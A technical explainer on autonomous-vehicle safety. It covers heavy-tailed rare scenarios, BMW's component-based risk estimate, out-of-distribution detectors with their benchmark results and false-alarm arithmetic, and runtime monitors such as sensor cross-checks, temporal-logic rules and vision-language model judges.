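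Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has made this argument since 2018. A distribution has a heavy tail when many rare events together account for a large share of the total. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two cases where a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The table shows what a billion miles of testing would achieve in each case if engineers then fixed every surprise they had seen. The last row adds the Good–Turing estimate.

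| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency of each kind** | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| **Surprises during the test** | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| **Kinds seen** | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| **Distance between surprises after the fixes** | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |
| **Chance that the next surprise in the test is new** | Close to 0% | About 99% |

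The developer can judge whether further testing will be worthwhile from the share of surprises seen only once, but not from the number of surprises per mile, which is the same in both cases.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner conclude that a heavy tail of rare scenarios could make it too expensive to find enough unknown hazards before release. In their example, a developer collects 100 million miles of road data for a simulator but still misses about 37% of the conditions that each occur, on average, once per 100 million miles. They propose releasing a car when the available evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, provided the developer then uses data from the road to reduce the uncertainty. Other road users would bear part of the risk while that data is collected.

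The numbers depend on the assumption that each condition needs its own fix. A forum post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, states this assumption directly, saying that rare problems differ in kind and that patching one won't fix the others. Alternatively, many conditions may expose the same weakness. If the planner in the invented example slowed down for cones even when the detector reported them with low confidence, the car would be safer whether old paint, wet asphalt or a line of fresh tar had misled the lane network. If the 10,000 conditions came from 50 equally common weaknesses, fixing one would remove 200 conditions, or 2% of the hazard instead of 0.01%.

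Experimental statistics offers some support for this view. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) relies on "sparsity of effects", the principle that a few factors and simple combinations of them explain most of a system's behaviour. But the principle describes typical outcomes, and a failure that occurs once in 100 million kilometres may come from one of the complicated combinations that engineers normally neglect.

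Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concedes that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations helps. More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* stresses that the right response can depend heavily on context. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a car trained on one may handle the other wrongly. Koopman also points out that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it targets.

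A developer could test the two positions on its own system's failures. Engineers would take 200 confirmed failures of the deployed checkpoint, set 100 aside, retrain the model on the other 100 and replay both groups. Nearly all the failures set aside would remain if each condition needs its own fix, but many would disappear if fixes generalise. Near-duplicates would have to stay in the same group, because otherwise a fix for one recording of the lane closure would seem to generalise when it also worked on another recording. The engineers would also have to check whether retraining caused new failures. Even a good result might overstate how well fixes generalise to undiscovered conditions, since the failures already found are probably the more common ones.

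Road data collected after an update can show a large improvement but not a small one. If the rate of surprises halves, a few dozen surprises before the update are enough to distinguish the change from chance. Detecting a 1% reduction would require tens of thousands.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that one heavy-tailed formula fits the rare extremes of both human and automated driving. This makes heavy tails in traffic more plausible in general, but it does not settle the dispute, because extreme behaviour by many vehicles could still have only a few causes.

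### BMW's calculation from component failures

Werling and colleagues describe BMW's bottom-up risk estimate for its Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For each hazardous scenario on their list, engineers estimate how often it occurs, how often each component fails in it, and how badly people would be hurt. They run a simulation that draws random values for these quantities, then add up the risks of the scenarios. The total must be lower than the risk from human drivers in the same conditions.

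In one of their examples, with numbers chosen for illustration, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's path. Customer cars meet this situation once every 50 hours. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 in 100,000, which gives about 1.1 such events per million hours. The limit for all scenarios combined is the human drivers' rate, 0.15 per million hours in the example, so this scenario alone reaches about seven times the limit. The engineers trace most of the risk to the car's speed and cap how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lane.

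The method needs far less data than testing the whole car, as another of their examples shows. A camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner) each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(encounters + 2), so that a sensor with a perfect record does not count as infallible. This gives *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the pedestrian, and if the sensors fail independently, the probability is

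*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

Engineers would need about 100,000 failure-free stops to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system, a hundred times as many encounters. This estimate is an average, not a 95% upper bound. An upper bound of 1.1 in 100,000 would require about 270,000 failure-free stops under the rule of three.

### When one condition defeats two sensors

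The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a shared condition, such as dense spray, blinds two of the three sensors in one of every 10,000 encounters. That condition alone causes 10 failures per 100,000 encounters, and the independent failures bring the total to about 11, which is about ten times what the original calculation predicted.

The test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem, because it has less than a 10% chance of including the shared condition even once. Engineers would need about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one encounter in 100,000. That is more testing than the calculation was supposed to avoid. They therefore have to rely mainly on knowledge of how the sensors work to argue that the sensors fail independently.

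Werling and colleagues take several steps to address this problem. They combine sensors that use different physical principles and train the sensors' networks on separate data. They estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario, since radar and lidar may both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background. When they know of a common cause, they add it to the model and split the data accordingly. For unidentified causes, they note that statistical models of dependent failures exist, but that engineers can hardly estimate the strength of the dependence from so few failures. Betschinske and colleagues mention one such model, the beta-binomial, which allows sensor errors to occur together more often than independence would predict.

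A triggering condition can also be a common cause of failure in two functions. Suppose the invented car's lane network misreads 1% of roadwork sites, and its object detector misses the cones at 1%. If these errors were independent, both would occur at one site in 10,000. But suppose they occur only at the 2% of sites that are dark and have bright old paint, and each function fails at half of those. Even if the two failures were independent of each other at those sites, both would occur at one roadwork site in 200, which is 50 times as often.

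The number of people at risk can also depend on the triggering condition. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to consider whether a triggering condition is more likely in the scenarios where a hazard can cause harm. For example, a road crew is likely to be working where cones stand over old paint, so multiplying the frequency of misleading paint by the average number of people on a freeway would greatly underestimate the danger.

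An average failure rate per kilometre does not show that a shared condition can cause many failures across a fleet at the same time. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman on a power cut that turns off all the traffic lights in a city. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis handle it correctly, 20 fail at once.

### Scenarios missing from the calculation

BMW's total includes only the scenarios on its list, so an overlooked scenario adds nothing to the calculated risk, however dangerous it is. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee a complete list, and they accept that they may have overlooked some hazardous scenarios. Other calculations of this kind have the same limitation, including the one Kodiak, a developer of automated trucks, uses to estimate collision rates by severity.

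Experience on the road could in principle test the total, and Werling and colleagues report that the cars in service were performing as expected. But confirming a rate as low as 0.15 severe injuries per million hours would take 20 million hours without a severe injury, or 20 years if 10,000 cars each used the system for 100 hours a year. BMW introduced the system in 2024, and *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reported that the company planned to drop it from the 7 Series in April 2026. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW cites weak demand and is continuing development.

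## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the vehicle drives

A hazardous scenario that the developer missed before release may still be detectable on the road, because the sensor data may differ from the training data of the car's networks. A runtime monitor (a component that checks inputs, internal signals or behaviour while the vehicle drives) can measure this difference in every frame as a novelty score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It is hard to find a score that rises in dangerous scenarios and a threshold that avoids constant false alarms.

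### Scores, thresholds and measures of quality

Most detectors for camera images score each pixel separately. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) defines the score as a function *s* that assigns a number to every pixel. The detector flags a pixel if its score exceeds a threshold *δ*. A lower *δ* catches more unfamiliar objects but also flags more of the ordinary road.

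Researchers use three measures to compare detectors:

- FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% detection. Researchers lower *δ* until the detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, then report the share of ordinary pixels that it also flags.
- Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that really are unfamiliar, averaged over different thresholds.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar pixel scores higher than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

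### Four ways to compute a novelty score

The scores that need the least computation use the network's confidence. A classification network computes a raw output *z*ₖ, called a logit, for each class *k*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, *p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ), and the novelty score is 1 − max *p*ₖ. The energy score, −log Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ), also depends on the overall size of the logits. With three classes, logits of 10, 7 and 7 give the top class a probability of 91%, and so do logits of 3, 0 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are −10.1 and −3.1. The second input has weak evidence for every class, and its higher energy marks it as less familiar.

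Neither score helps when a network is confidently wrong, which is common with objects of unknown classes. Shoeb and colleagues tested simple scores on LostAndFound, a set of road photographs with small obstacles. The entropy of the softmax probabilities reached an AP of 37%, and the largest logit, which behaves much like the energy score, reached 60%. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about objects cut from other image collections, raised the AP to 85% but reduced accuracy on familiar classes by about 2 percentage points.

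Distance-based scores use features, the internal numbers with which a network represents an image or a patch of it. The Mahalanobis distance *d* of a feature vector *x* from the training data is given by

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the mean of the training features and Σ their covariance matrix. It measures deviations relative to the usual spread. If one feature usually varies by 10 and another by 1, a deviation of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first and as 5 in the second. The formula assumes a single cloud of data, which fits poorly if day and night recordings form two separate clouds. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training examples, but the car must store those examples and search them in every frame. The detector PixOOD reduces the burden by condensing the training features into 1,000 prototypes per class, as de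 Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, explain. It flags a patch if no known class plausibly accounts for both its logit and its distance to the nearest prototype.

Density models estimate how probable a feature vector is under the training data. Shoeb and colleagues warn in their survey that these models sometimes assign higher probability to images from a different dataset than to their training images. A likelihood ratio can help because it compares the density of familiar classes with the density of example unknown objects. In their work on adaptive networks, Shoeb and colleagues designed such a ratio to fall once the network has learned a new class, so that the detector stops flagging it.

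Reconstruction scores measure how much the input differs from a version that a second network generates. In one method, the generator redraws the image from the perception network's map of classes. If the perception network labels a fallen box as road, the generator draws road there, and the difference from the input reveals the box. The extra generation step makes this slow.

A world model's error in predicting the next sensor data can also serve as a score for unfamiliarity. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), a framework for robots, divides each error by the standard deviation that the model predicted for it. It then averages the result over several time steps and calculates its Mahalanobis distance from the errors in normal operation. On a road, swirling leaves would add little to such a score if the model had predicted a wide range of movement, while a parked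 truck that slid sideways would add a lot.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Its disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, H(*p̄*) − mean H(*p*ᵢ), where H(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ. Suppose one network is certain that a patch is road and another is certain that it is an obstacle. The average prediction is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each network's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both networks had answered 50:50, the entropy of the average prediction would still be 1 bit but the disagreement would be zero, which would indicate an ambiguous input and not necessarily an unfamiliar one.

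Ensembles need a lot of computation because every member must process the input. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) reports 861 milliseconds per lidar scan for an ensemble that ran its members in turn. Running them in parallel took 287 milliseconds and 5.7 GB of memory. The paper's own feature-based detector, LIDO, took 38 milliseconds and 0.6 GB.

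The next table gives one or two examples from each family, with results that Shoeb and colleagues report for the obstacle track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) benchmark.

| Family | Main extra cost | Example and its FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Almost none | Maximum softmax, 16.6% |
| Distance or density | Reference features or a density model | Embedding density, 46.4%; PixOOD, 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | A generative network | Image resynthesis, 4.7% |
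| Ensemble | One full network per member | Deep ensemble, 77.2% |

The examples date from different years and use different underlying networks, so they cannot be used to rank the families. The two results for distance and density suggest that the choice of features can matter more than the formula. The ensemble entry used total uncertainty, which also rises for ambiguous but familiar inputs. In Mosco and colleagues' comparison on real lidar data, an ensemble came second to LIDO.

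### Fog, new objects and familiar objects in the wrong place

An input can be unfamiliar even when the car is within its ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the European sign from the few training images available. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how the developer configured the training. A score that only compares inputs with the training data could miss this failure, because the data contain the sign.

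Scores also differ in the kinds of change they detect. The table follows from how each score works and describes tendencies.

| Change | Scores likely to respond | Scores likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as fog or a dirty lens | Distance or density for the whole image; prediction error if the change is sudden | Confidence, if the network remains sure of wrong answers |
| New type of object, such as unusual fallen cargo | Distance, energy or reconstruction for each patch or pixel | Averages over the whole image, if the object is small |
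| Familiar objects in a new arrangement, such as cones across a marked lane | Detectors trained on misplaced objects; sometimes ensembles | Confidence, and distance for each patch, because every part is familiar |

A change in appearance, such as fog around a cone, alters the input but not the correct label. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that light fog was hard to detect but had little effect on how accurately the tested networks labelled the scene, so missing it does little harm. Prediction error can help a system handle sudden sensor faults as well as detect them. In driving simulations, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) used a world model's prediction error, or "surprise", to reject corrupted sensor inputs, which helped keep the driving stable.

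Poor visibility can also make new objects harder to detect. When *ClimaOoD* (2025) tested four detectors on synthetic road scenes, all did worse in adverse conditions. The largest drops were in tunnels and at night, where AP fell by 3 to 5 percentage points.

Many current detectors have the most difficulty with new arrangements of familiar objects. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that detectors rely too heavily on unusual texture. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside and dangerous in the lane, but it looks the same in both places. Mu and colleagues therefore took objects from the background of street photographs, pasted them onto the road in the same kind of scene, and trained their detector, LARAD, to flag them. Adding these images, more than 6,000 of them, raised AP on the RoadAnomaly benchmark from 92.1% to 94.1%. That benchmark covers road anomalies in general, so the gain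 does not show how well the detector handles misplaced familiar objects.

In the invented lane closure, LARAD might flag the cones that the object detector reported with low confidence, but it might also flag the cones at every set of roadworks that the car already handles well. A world model would probably miss the closure, because stationary cones move through the camera image in a predictable way as the car approaches. The members of an ensemble might predict different lanes if they had learned to weigh paint and cones differently. However, if following the paint was correct in nearly all the training recordings, they would all predict the same wrong lane.

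### Current benchmark results

In July 2026, Mu and colleagues compared LARAD with other detectors, including PixOOD, on the main public benchmarks for camera images. Each cell in the table gives AP first and FPR95 second.

| Benchmark | Content | LARAD | PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC anomaly track | Varied, conspicuous objects | 96.6% / 2.5% | 68.9% / 54.3% |
| SMIYC obstacle track | Small hazards on the road | 90.6% / 0.07% | 88.9% / 0.3% |
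| RoadAnomaly | Unusual objects, different camera positions | 94.1% / 4.0% | 96.4% / 4.3% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Small real obstacles | 77.8% / 11.6% | 93.6% / 0.5% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Objects pasted into photographs | 98.0% / 0.04% | Not reported |

PixOOD is far better than LARAD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found but flags more than half of the ordinary pixels on SMIYC's anomaly track. A developer who saw only one of these results could choose the wrong detector. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track without retraining, so retraining may not be necessary for a strong result.

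Camera benchmarks usually count only pixels on or near the road. De Martino and colleagues measured how much this rule helps on LostAndFound. Within the road region, their version of PixOOD had an FPR95 of 1.8% and an AP of 87.5%. On the full image, FPR95 rose to 70.5% and AP fell to 0.2%, because the detector also flagged large areas away from the road. A car can use another network to find the road and ignore everything else, but if that network mistakenly excludes an obstacle from the road region, the detector never checks it.

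Results for lidar are much weaker. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) provides a benchmark of real lidar recordings, with labels for every point on unexpected objects that researchers had placed on roads. On the STU test set, LIDO reached an FPR95 of 34.3% and an AP of 15.0%, and the ensemble reached 58.1% and 5.2%. LIDO was trained on recordings from a different lidar, which makes the test harder but also more like a change of sensor supplier.

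Detectors must also run on a car's computer. De Martino and colleagues aimed for 25 frames per second and reached 75 on an embedded NVIDIA processor, using 0.44 joules per frame. That speed was for images 640 pixels wide, while the 1.8% result came from images 2,048 pixels wide. In their railway tests, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels raised FPR95 from 30% to 37%. A reviewer should therefore ask for accuracy and speed measured at the same image size.

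### Why a small false positive rate produces so many alarms

A monitor that runs ten times a second checks 36,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Suppose the car encounters one hazardous unfamiliar scenario per 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 95% of them. In 1,000 hours, the monitor will raise about 36,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 38,000 is real.

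This calculation counts each novelty as one alarm but counts every false positive frame separately. It is fairer to group consecutive flagged frames into events. If a typical false alarm lasts 12 frames, for example while the car passes an odd shadow, the 36 flagged frames an hour form three events. About one event in 3,200 is then a real novelty. For one event in ten to be real, the monitor could raise only one false event every 117 hours, about 350 times fewer than three an hour.

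Requiring several flagged frames in a row also reduces false alarms, mainly by removing brief flickers. Most persistent false alarms remain, because a shadow that confuses the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. Errors in different frames are therefore rarely independent, and three consecutive false positives occur more often than the once in about 28,000 hours expected if they were. Waiting for three flagged frames delays a real alarm by two frames, during which a car at 100 km/h travels between 5 and 6 m.

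The pixel rates in benchmarks cannot replace these event rates. An FPR95 of 1.8% means that the detector wrongly flags about 9,400 pixels in an image with 524,000 road pixels. If these pixels form one patch, the car may brake for an obstacle that isn't there, but if they are scattered, a simple filter may remove them all. The benchmarks that Shoeb and colleagues examined discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. This hides scattered false detections but can also remove a small object that was detected correctly.

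### Setting the threshold

ISO/PAS 8800 is the specification for AI safety in road vehicles. According to *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), out-of-distribution detection is one of the verification and validation activities that the specification adds to older standards.

1. Sort the recordings by type of condition, such as dense fog, fallen cargo or roadworks at night, and hold out whole types from training. Keeping the near-duplicate frames of each drive together is not enough, because two drives may show the same type of roadworks.
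2. Choose the threshold with some of the held-out types and many hours of ordinary driving. Count false alarms as events per hour, and weigh them against missed novelties.
3. Fix the threshold and test it once on held-out types that played no part in choosing it. Report each type separately, because a detector that finds all fallen cargo and no lane closures might still have a respectable average.
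4. Repeat the test with slightly higher and lower thresholds. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some detectors work only within a narrow range of scores, so that a small change in the threshold greatly affects the result.

For the second step, let *F* be the number of false events per hour, *D* the share of hazardous novelties detected, *λ* the number of such novelties per hour and *R* the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per hour, in units of one false alarm, is

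*C* = *F* + *Rλ*(1 − *D*).

The table compares three invented thresholds for *λ* = 1 per 1,000 hours.

| Threshold | False events per hour | Novelties detected | Cost if *R* = 10,000 | Cost if *R* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 95% | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 80% | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| High | 0.01 | 50% | 5.0 | 50.0 |

The medium threshold is best at the lower cost ratio and the low threshold at the higher one. The ratio depends on what the car does after an alarm. Needless hard braking on a freeway can cause a crash, while a needless recording uses only some storage and an engineer's time. One detector can therefore use a low threshold for recording and a higher one for intervening. Nobody knows *λ* exactly, so the developer should check whether the chosen threshold remains best across a plausible range of values.

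Researchers often choose thresholds using criteria that ignore these consequences. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) chose thresholds that maximised the detection rate minus the false positive rate, and its monitors for a lane-mapping network flagged between 16% and 50% of all frames. Flagging so many frames is reasonable in a study where large errors are common, but a car could not respond to that many alarms.

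The final test needs many unrelated novelties. By the rule of three, if a detector finds all of about 60 novelties, the developer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of similar ones. SMIYC's obstacle track contains only 31 different obstacles. By the same rule, to show that false events occur less than once every 117 hours, the developer would need about 350 hours of representative driving without one.

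Outlier exposure makes it harder to keep the test independent, because objects used in training no longer count as unknown. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their survey because its pasted objects resemble the training images that this technique uses. LARAD, which also learned from pasted objects, had an FPR95 of 0.04% on Fishyscapes Static and 11.6% on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the obstacles' small size, but the resemblance between Fishyscapes Static and the training images may explain part of the gap.

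### Predicting the system's own errors

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss failures on familiar inputs. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) searched for failures by comparing two models that had learned the same task in different ways. The models' disagreements revealed categories of failure, most often in situations that seemed normal.

Advani and colleagues measured how well novelty predicts the failures of VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They used 5,119 frames of recorded city driving and counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. VAD failed in 31% of frames. Novelty scores for the camera features and for VAD's internal map of its surroundings had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, so they predicted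 these failures little or no better than chance.

The researchers then trained small networks to predict the failures directly. A monitor that used VAD's internal planning features reached an AUROC of 0.84. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.90, and adding the internal features did not improve it. A carmaker might therefore be able to build a useful monitor for a supplier's planner without access to the planner's internal features.

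Novelty scores were more informative for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes. They predicted large errors in lane position with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73, while a monitor trained on the network's output reached 0.83. The evaluation excluded frames in which LaneSegNet matched no real lane, so it does not show whether the monitor can detect completely missed lanes.

A monitor can also score highly by recognising difficult manoeuvres instead of individual failures. VAD's heading errors were much more common in turns, so the driving command alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.80. On strongly curved paths, where these errors were most frequent, every monitor was close to chance. The best monitors reached only about 0.70 at detecting planned paths that came within 1 m of another road user, which is more relevant to safety. All these tests compared planned paths with recordings, so they did not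 show how errors can grow or disappear when VAD controls the vehicle.

A trained monitor can also help engineers understand when errors occur. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that groups driving conditions by weather, type of scene, time of day and image quality, and learns a readable rule for each group. For example, a rule might be that the object detector is reliable on a clear day in a city street with good image contrast. The monitor also records how often perception fails in each group and adds a margin for sampling error. If perception failed in 20 of 1,000 images, the estimate would be 2% and the upper limit at the 95% level about 2.9%. Engineers can update the rules after they retrain the perception network, because a monitor trained on the old network's errors can become outdated.

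Such a monitor can only use the conditions it measures. Without an entry for old paint, it would group the invented lane closure with thousands of uneventful night drives, and the lane estimate would appear reliable because that group's average error rate is low. A monitor that checked the lane network's output would find a smooth lane of normal width, because the old markings are intact. Engineers could train either monitor to recognise the closure if they had recordings of the car failing there, but the scenario would then already be known.

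## Detecting unsafe behaviour when the input looks familiar

In the hypothetical lane closure, most novelty scores would be low because the training data contained plenty of cones, darkness and lane markings. But the planned path leads into the closed lane. A runtime monitor can still detect the error if it compares the car's estimate of the scene, or its plan, with other information.

| Check | What it compares | What it needs |
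|---|---|---|
| Cross-sensor | Cameras, radar, lidar and map with each other | Sources that fail for different reasons, accurately aligned |
| Plausibility | The current scene with earlier ones and with the laws of motion | Tracks of objects over time |
| Formal rule | The plan with limits on distance, speed and drivable area | A rule written in advance, and a correct scene |
| Semantic | The car's behaviour with a language model's judgement of the scene | General knowledge of roads, and computing time |

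### When the sensors or the map disagree

A lidar supplies its own light, so it can detect an unlit object that a camera misses at night. If the lidar returns points from something half a metre tall in the lane but the camera's object list shows an empty road, the monitor can raise an alarm without identifying the object.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) describes an architecture that uses such comparisons. Several different neural networks each produce a list of objects, and a voter excludes any network whose output deviates too far from the others. The car also has a fallback that doesn't use machine learning. It clusters lidar points and classifies the clusters by shape, for example rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians.

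This design might still fail at the lane closure. If two of the three networks learned from similar recordings and both miss the cones, the voter could exclude the third network, which detected them. The car switches to the lidar fallback when another monitor finds an object unlike the training data, but cones resemble the training data and so would not trigger the switch. Engineers would also have to add a cone shape to the fallback.

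A disagreement does not show which source is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier ones and comparing each sensor's output with the prediction. If the camera's output differs from the prediction and the radar's does not, the camera is more likely to be wrong. This helps with a sudden fault, but if a camera network has missed the cones since they came into range, its output would match a prediction made from its own earlier output.

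Two sensors can also disagree when both are working. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists vibration that shifts sensors relative to each other and temperature changes that make their calibration drift. An alignment error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 60 m away by about 1 m, enough to put a cone on the wrong side of a lane marking. A monitor that compares sensors must therefore tolerate some disagreement, which makes it less sensitive to real errors.

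Stored maps are a weak check on lane estimates at roadworks. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) points out that they often lack temporary lane diversions, and *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem. At the lane closure, an outdated map would show the lane running straight ahead, matching the lane network's wrong estimate. A monitor that counted this match as confirmation would make the estimate look more trustworthy.

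### Objects that vanish

Some errors can be detected without a second sensor because they break the laws of motion. If a truck's estimated position jumps 5 m sideways in a tenth of a second, the truck would have to be moving sideways at 180 km/h. An object also cannot disappear from the road unless it leaves the sensor's field of view or something hides it.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives an example from the CARLA driving simulator. A car turned into low sun, and its camera-based detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had tracked the pedestrian before the glare, so it raised an alarm when the track ended inside the area it was watching.

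At the lane closure, the confidence of the cone detections might repeatedly cross the planner's cut-off, so that cones appear and vanish as the car approaches. A plausibility check could flag that. If the confidence stays below the cut-off throughout, no cone enters the planner's object list and the check has nothing to flag. To catch that case, the monitor would need the detector's raw output, including the weak detections that the planner discards.

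### A rule for the lane closure

Formal rules state in advance what the car must or must not do. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) names several families, including responsibility-sensitive safety and signal temporal logic. Responsibility-sensitive safety defines safe distances and requires a response, such as braking, when the car violates them. Signal temporal logic is a language for stating conditions on measured signals over time. These methods work on physical quantities such as distance and speed. A rule about keeping clear of other vehicles would not flag a car driving into an empty closed lane.

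Engineers can write a rule for the closure by using a template from Yang and Wang, "if *C* holds, then within a set time *R* must hold":

G( *n* ≥ 3 ∧ *d* < 80 → F[0, 0.5] (*g* > 0.3) ).

G means "at every moment" and F[0, 0.5] means "at some point within the next 0.5 s". The number *n* counts detected cones that form a line across the car's lane, with no more than 15 m between neighbours, and *d* is the distance in metres to the first of them. The gap *g* is the smallest distance in metres between that line and the area the car plans to cover in the next three seconds. It is zero if the plan crosses the line. A plan that changes lanes or stops before the cones satisfies the rule.

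Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the monitor detects a line of six cones 80 m ahead. If the car's planned path still crosses the line half a second later, the monitor raises an alarm. The car is then 66 m from the cones and can stop in time if it immediately brakes at about 6 m/s², which is hard braking but possible on a dry road.

In the invented car, however, the object detector reports the cones with low confidence. If the monitor receives the same filtered object list as the planner, *n* is 0. The "if" part of the rule is then false, so the rule counts as satisfied at every moment while the car drives into the closed lane. The monitor may also find no line if the detector reports only two of the six cones, or if a missing cone leaves a gap of more than 15 m. *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization* (2026) warns that cones and barriers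 often stand so irregularly and far apart that the boundary is unclear. A larger permitted gap would catch more closures, but it would also join unrelated cones.

Yang and Wang's experiment shows the same weakness. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In the other two, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the monitor did not apply the rule about pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose another rule that the software must never label a pedestrian as a statue. Checking this rule requires the true label, which is available in a simulator but not to a car on the road.

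The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% per run. If each run represented one minute of driving, a 3.6% rate would mean about two false alarms an hour.

A rule can depend less on perception if it needs less information about the scene. For example, a rule could forbid the car's planned path from passing through any cluster of lidar points more than 30 cm tall. This rule needs no cone detector and would probably catch the lane closure, because the slanting row puts several cones directly in the car's path. It would also stop the car for a tall weed or a blowing plastic bag.

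### Asking a language model whether the behaviour makes sense

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Because it is trained on a wide range of material, it may recognise that a row of cones closes a lane even if nobody wrote a rule for that situation.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLM on 235 computer-generated clips. Some of the clips that should raise an alarm showed the car reacting to a harmless object, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard, and others showed it ignoring a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. The VLM received up to 2.5 seconds of video from before the decisive moment and chose whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compared its choice with a description of how the car had moved.

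*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare et al., 2026) tested a smaller vision-language model on five-second windows from clips made for the British driving theory test. The model answered with one word, "Normal" or "Anomaly".

| | Adejumo and colleagues | Runwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 83.0% | 59.8% |
| **Anomalies detected** | 85 of 110 | 51 of 66 |
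| **False alarms** | 15 of 125 normal clips | 84 of 180 normal windows |
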